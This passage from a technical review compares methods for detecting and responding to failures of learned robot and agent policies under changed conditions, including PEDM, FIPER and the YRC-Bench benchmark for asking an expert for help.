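| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Box that moves by itself | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

The detectors no longer perform alike. Averaged over the five tasks, PEDM flagged 65 per cent of the drops in time, the multi-step predictor 55 per cent and the nearest-state detector 52 per cent. With the heavier box, the nearest-state detector caught only 10 per cent, because the arm's observations do not include weight and a heavy box looks ordinary until the arm tries to move it. It did best when the box started near the edge, catching 92 per cent, because that position is unusual from the first step.

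Most of the drop-free episodes also triggered an alarm. Haider and colleagues count these as false alarms, but the same alarms improve the detector's score in the AUROC column because the task had changed. Some of these alarms may be due to chance. The rewards suggest that an episode lasts about 50 steps. If a detector flagged each step independently with a probability of 1 per cent, 39 per cent of episodes would contain an alarm even in the original task. The nearest-state detector flagged 40 per cent of the drop-free episodes with the heavier box, so it may hardly have detected the extra weight.

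These percentages mean that PEDM raised timely alarms for about 122 of the 198 drops, and raised alarms in about 227 of the 302 episodes without a drop. If stopping the arm always worked, PEDM would have prevented about three in five drops, but it would also have interrupted three in four harmless episodes. That trade-off could be worthwhile near people but not in a warehouse.

The figures do not show that the combined system would be this safe, because Haider and colleagues looked for the last moment at which stopping helped, and stopping much earlier may have a different result. The clearest worry is the moving box, which slides across the table at a quarter of a metre per second. With this box, all three detectors raised an alarm in every episode in which the policy had avoided a drop. If the arm had stopped at each alarm, some of those boxes might have slid off the table.

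The robot still delivered the box in 82 of 100 episodes when it weighed twenty times as much as normal, which also goes against Haider and colleagues' expectation in their PEDM paper that a severe change harms the policy.

### Predicting failure without examples of failure

Römer and colleagues combine both targets in FIPER, a system for robots trained by imitation learning. They avoid using examples of failure, partly because deliberately causing accidents endangers the robot and its surroundings. FIPER assumes that an approaching failure has two signs, unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. It works in four steps:

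1. A network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. The mismatch between their outputs is the observation score, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.
2. At each decision, the system draws a batch of possible action sequences from the policy and measures their entropy. This is the action score.
3. It adds up each score over a short window of recent decisions, since the policy can often cope with a brief oddity.
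4. It raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. The thresholds vary over the course of a run, and conformal calibration sets them from separate successful runs.

The action score uses entropy because variance can be the same whether a robot has two good options or is uncertain what to do. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and half of its sampled steering commands are −1 and half are +1. Their variance is 1. Commands spread evenly between −1.73 and +1.73 also have a variance of 1, but many of them steer straight at the obstacle. If we sort the commands into ten equal bins, the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

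Requiring both signs reduces needless alarms but can make the detector miss more failures. If the observation score catches 90 per cent of failures and the action score catches 80 per cent, the combination catches between 70 and 80 per cent. It misses failures in which a robot is confident in an unfamiliar place, so it offers little protection against goal misgeneralisation. FIPER computes its observation score from the policy's internal description of the image, which Römer and colleagues chose because oddities there are better signs of failure than oddities in the raw image. This choice would be a disadvantage for detecting a forest fire that the policy has learned to ignore.

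Römer and colleagues report that, in five simulated and real environments, FIPER separated failures from harmless unfamiliar situations better than earlier methods, with the highest accuracy and the shortest detection time. But their formal limit on false alarms comes from successful runs in familiar conditions, so it does not limit how often the alarm sounds when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar ones.

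*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) also studies imitation learning for robot manipulation. It combines one learned score with thresholds that vary over time, and reports that the system detected previously unseen kinds of failure. Römer and colleagues object that the score depends only on observations, and that a policy's actions may give an earlier warning.

These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. An imitator learns from demonstrations that mostly succeed, while a lander trained in a simulator has usually crashed many times, so a detector has many examples of failure to learn from. But those crashes come from earlier, less skilled policies in an unaltered simulator, and may not resemble the way a trained lander fails with a weak engine.

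### Asking for help

Some researchers let the agent ask for help and judge it by the outcome. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built YRC-Bench, a benchmark named for "yield and request control". A novice agent that has mastered its training tasks faces altered ones, such as larger mazes or harder game levels. At every step, a coordination rule decides whether the novice or an expert acts. The engineer has to choose this rule without access to the expert or the altered tasks.

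Each step with the expert costs a share $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step, $\bar R$:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar R.$$

All the test tasks differ from the training tasks, so an agent whose detector correctly recognised this at every step would always hand over. At $\alpha = 1$, that earns about zero. To earn more, the agent has to find the unfamiliar steps it can handle alone.

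Predicting failure is not quite enough either, because the best moment to ask for help depends on how much the help would improve the result. Suppose the expert's average reward is 2 points per step and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so that the agent loses 1 point for each step the expert takes. Handing over for 30 steps is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the 30 points lost. If the expert would fail too, the agent gains nothing by asking, even if it is certain to fail on its own.

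To choose a threshold without the expert, Danesh and colleagues simulate the novice and expert on the training tasks. They train a weakened novice, use the real novice as its expert, and select the rule that works best for this pair. This requires a rough idea of how badly the real novice will do on the altered tasks, which an engineer may not have if she did not foresee the change. They also left out environments where they could not create a suitable weakened novice.

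They compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks for a robot arm. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Deep SVDD is an OOD detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and flags inputs that it maps far from that point. Rules based on the novice's confidence in its next action did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments.

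This is some evidence for using the agent's uncertainty instead of the unfamiliarity of its inputs, but Deep SVDD was the only OOD detector in the comparison and, unlike PEDM, it does not predict transitions. The success of random requests also suggests that confidence was often a weak guide to when the agent should ask for help. When Danesh and colleagues trained coordination rules with full access to the expert and the altered tasks, rules that used the raw observations did better than rules that used only the novice's internal signals in 15 of the 19 environments. A novice that has only learned to work alone may not have learned to recognise when it needs help.

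### What happens after the alarm

The fallback can also be unsafe. If Sinha and colleagues' drone responds to an alarm by landing immediately with limited sensing, it may land on a busy road. The engineer therefore has to test the fallback in the conditions that trigger it. If a broken camera is the usual cause of the alarm, a controller that needs a working camera to land safely is of little use.

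The choice of fallback also changes which alarms count as timely. Stopping the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops with the moving box. A fallback that caught the box might prevent more of them and need less warning, which would raise the detector's detection rate without changing its scores.

An engineer can also match the response to the evidence. An unfamiliar observation might justify alerting the operator or slowing down, with a full stop reserved for signs of imminent failure. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data, so that errors in its learned model do less harm. The drone can do this before anyone knows whether the situation is dangerous.

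Handing control to an expert also changes the data the novice sees. Danesh and colleagues note that the expert's presence is a change, since the novice trained alone. If the expert returns control in a posture the novice would never have adopted, the novice may face an unfamiliar state even though the original problem is over. In Lan and colleagues' relay experiments, agents often failed after such a change of control, even in an unaltered simulator. A detector fitted on the novice's own runs may raise the alarm again immediately, and control could pass back and forth. The engineer needs rules for both taking and returning control, and recordings of the novice continuing from states the expert reached.

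Interventions also make it hard to tell whether an alarm was right. Suppose an expert takes over after each of 100 alarms and every run ends well. The novice might have failed in all of those runs or in none. Haider and colleagues could find out by restarting the simulator without the intervention, but nobody can restart a real flight. The engineer could instead leave the novice in control after ten of the alarms, chosen at random. If three of those runs failed, she would estimate the failure rate at 30 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A more precise estimate would require ignoring more alarms, which is acceptable only where a failure would do little harm.
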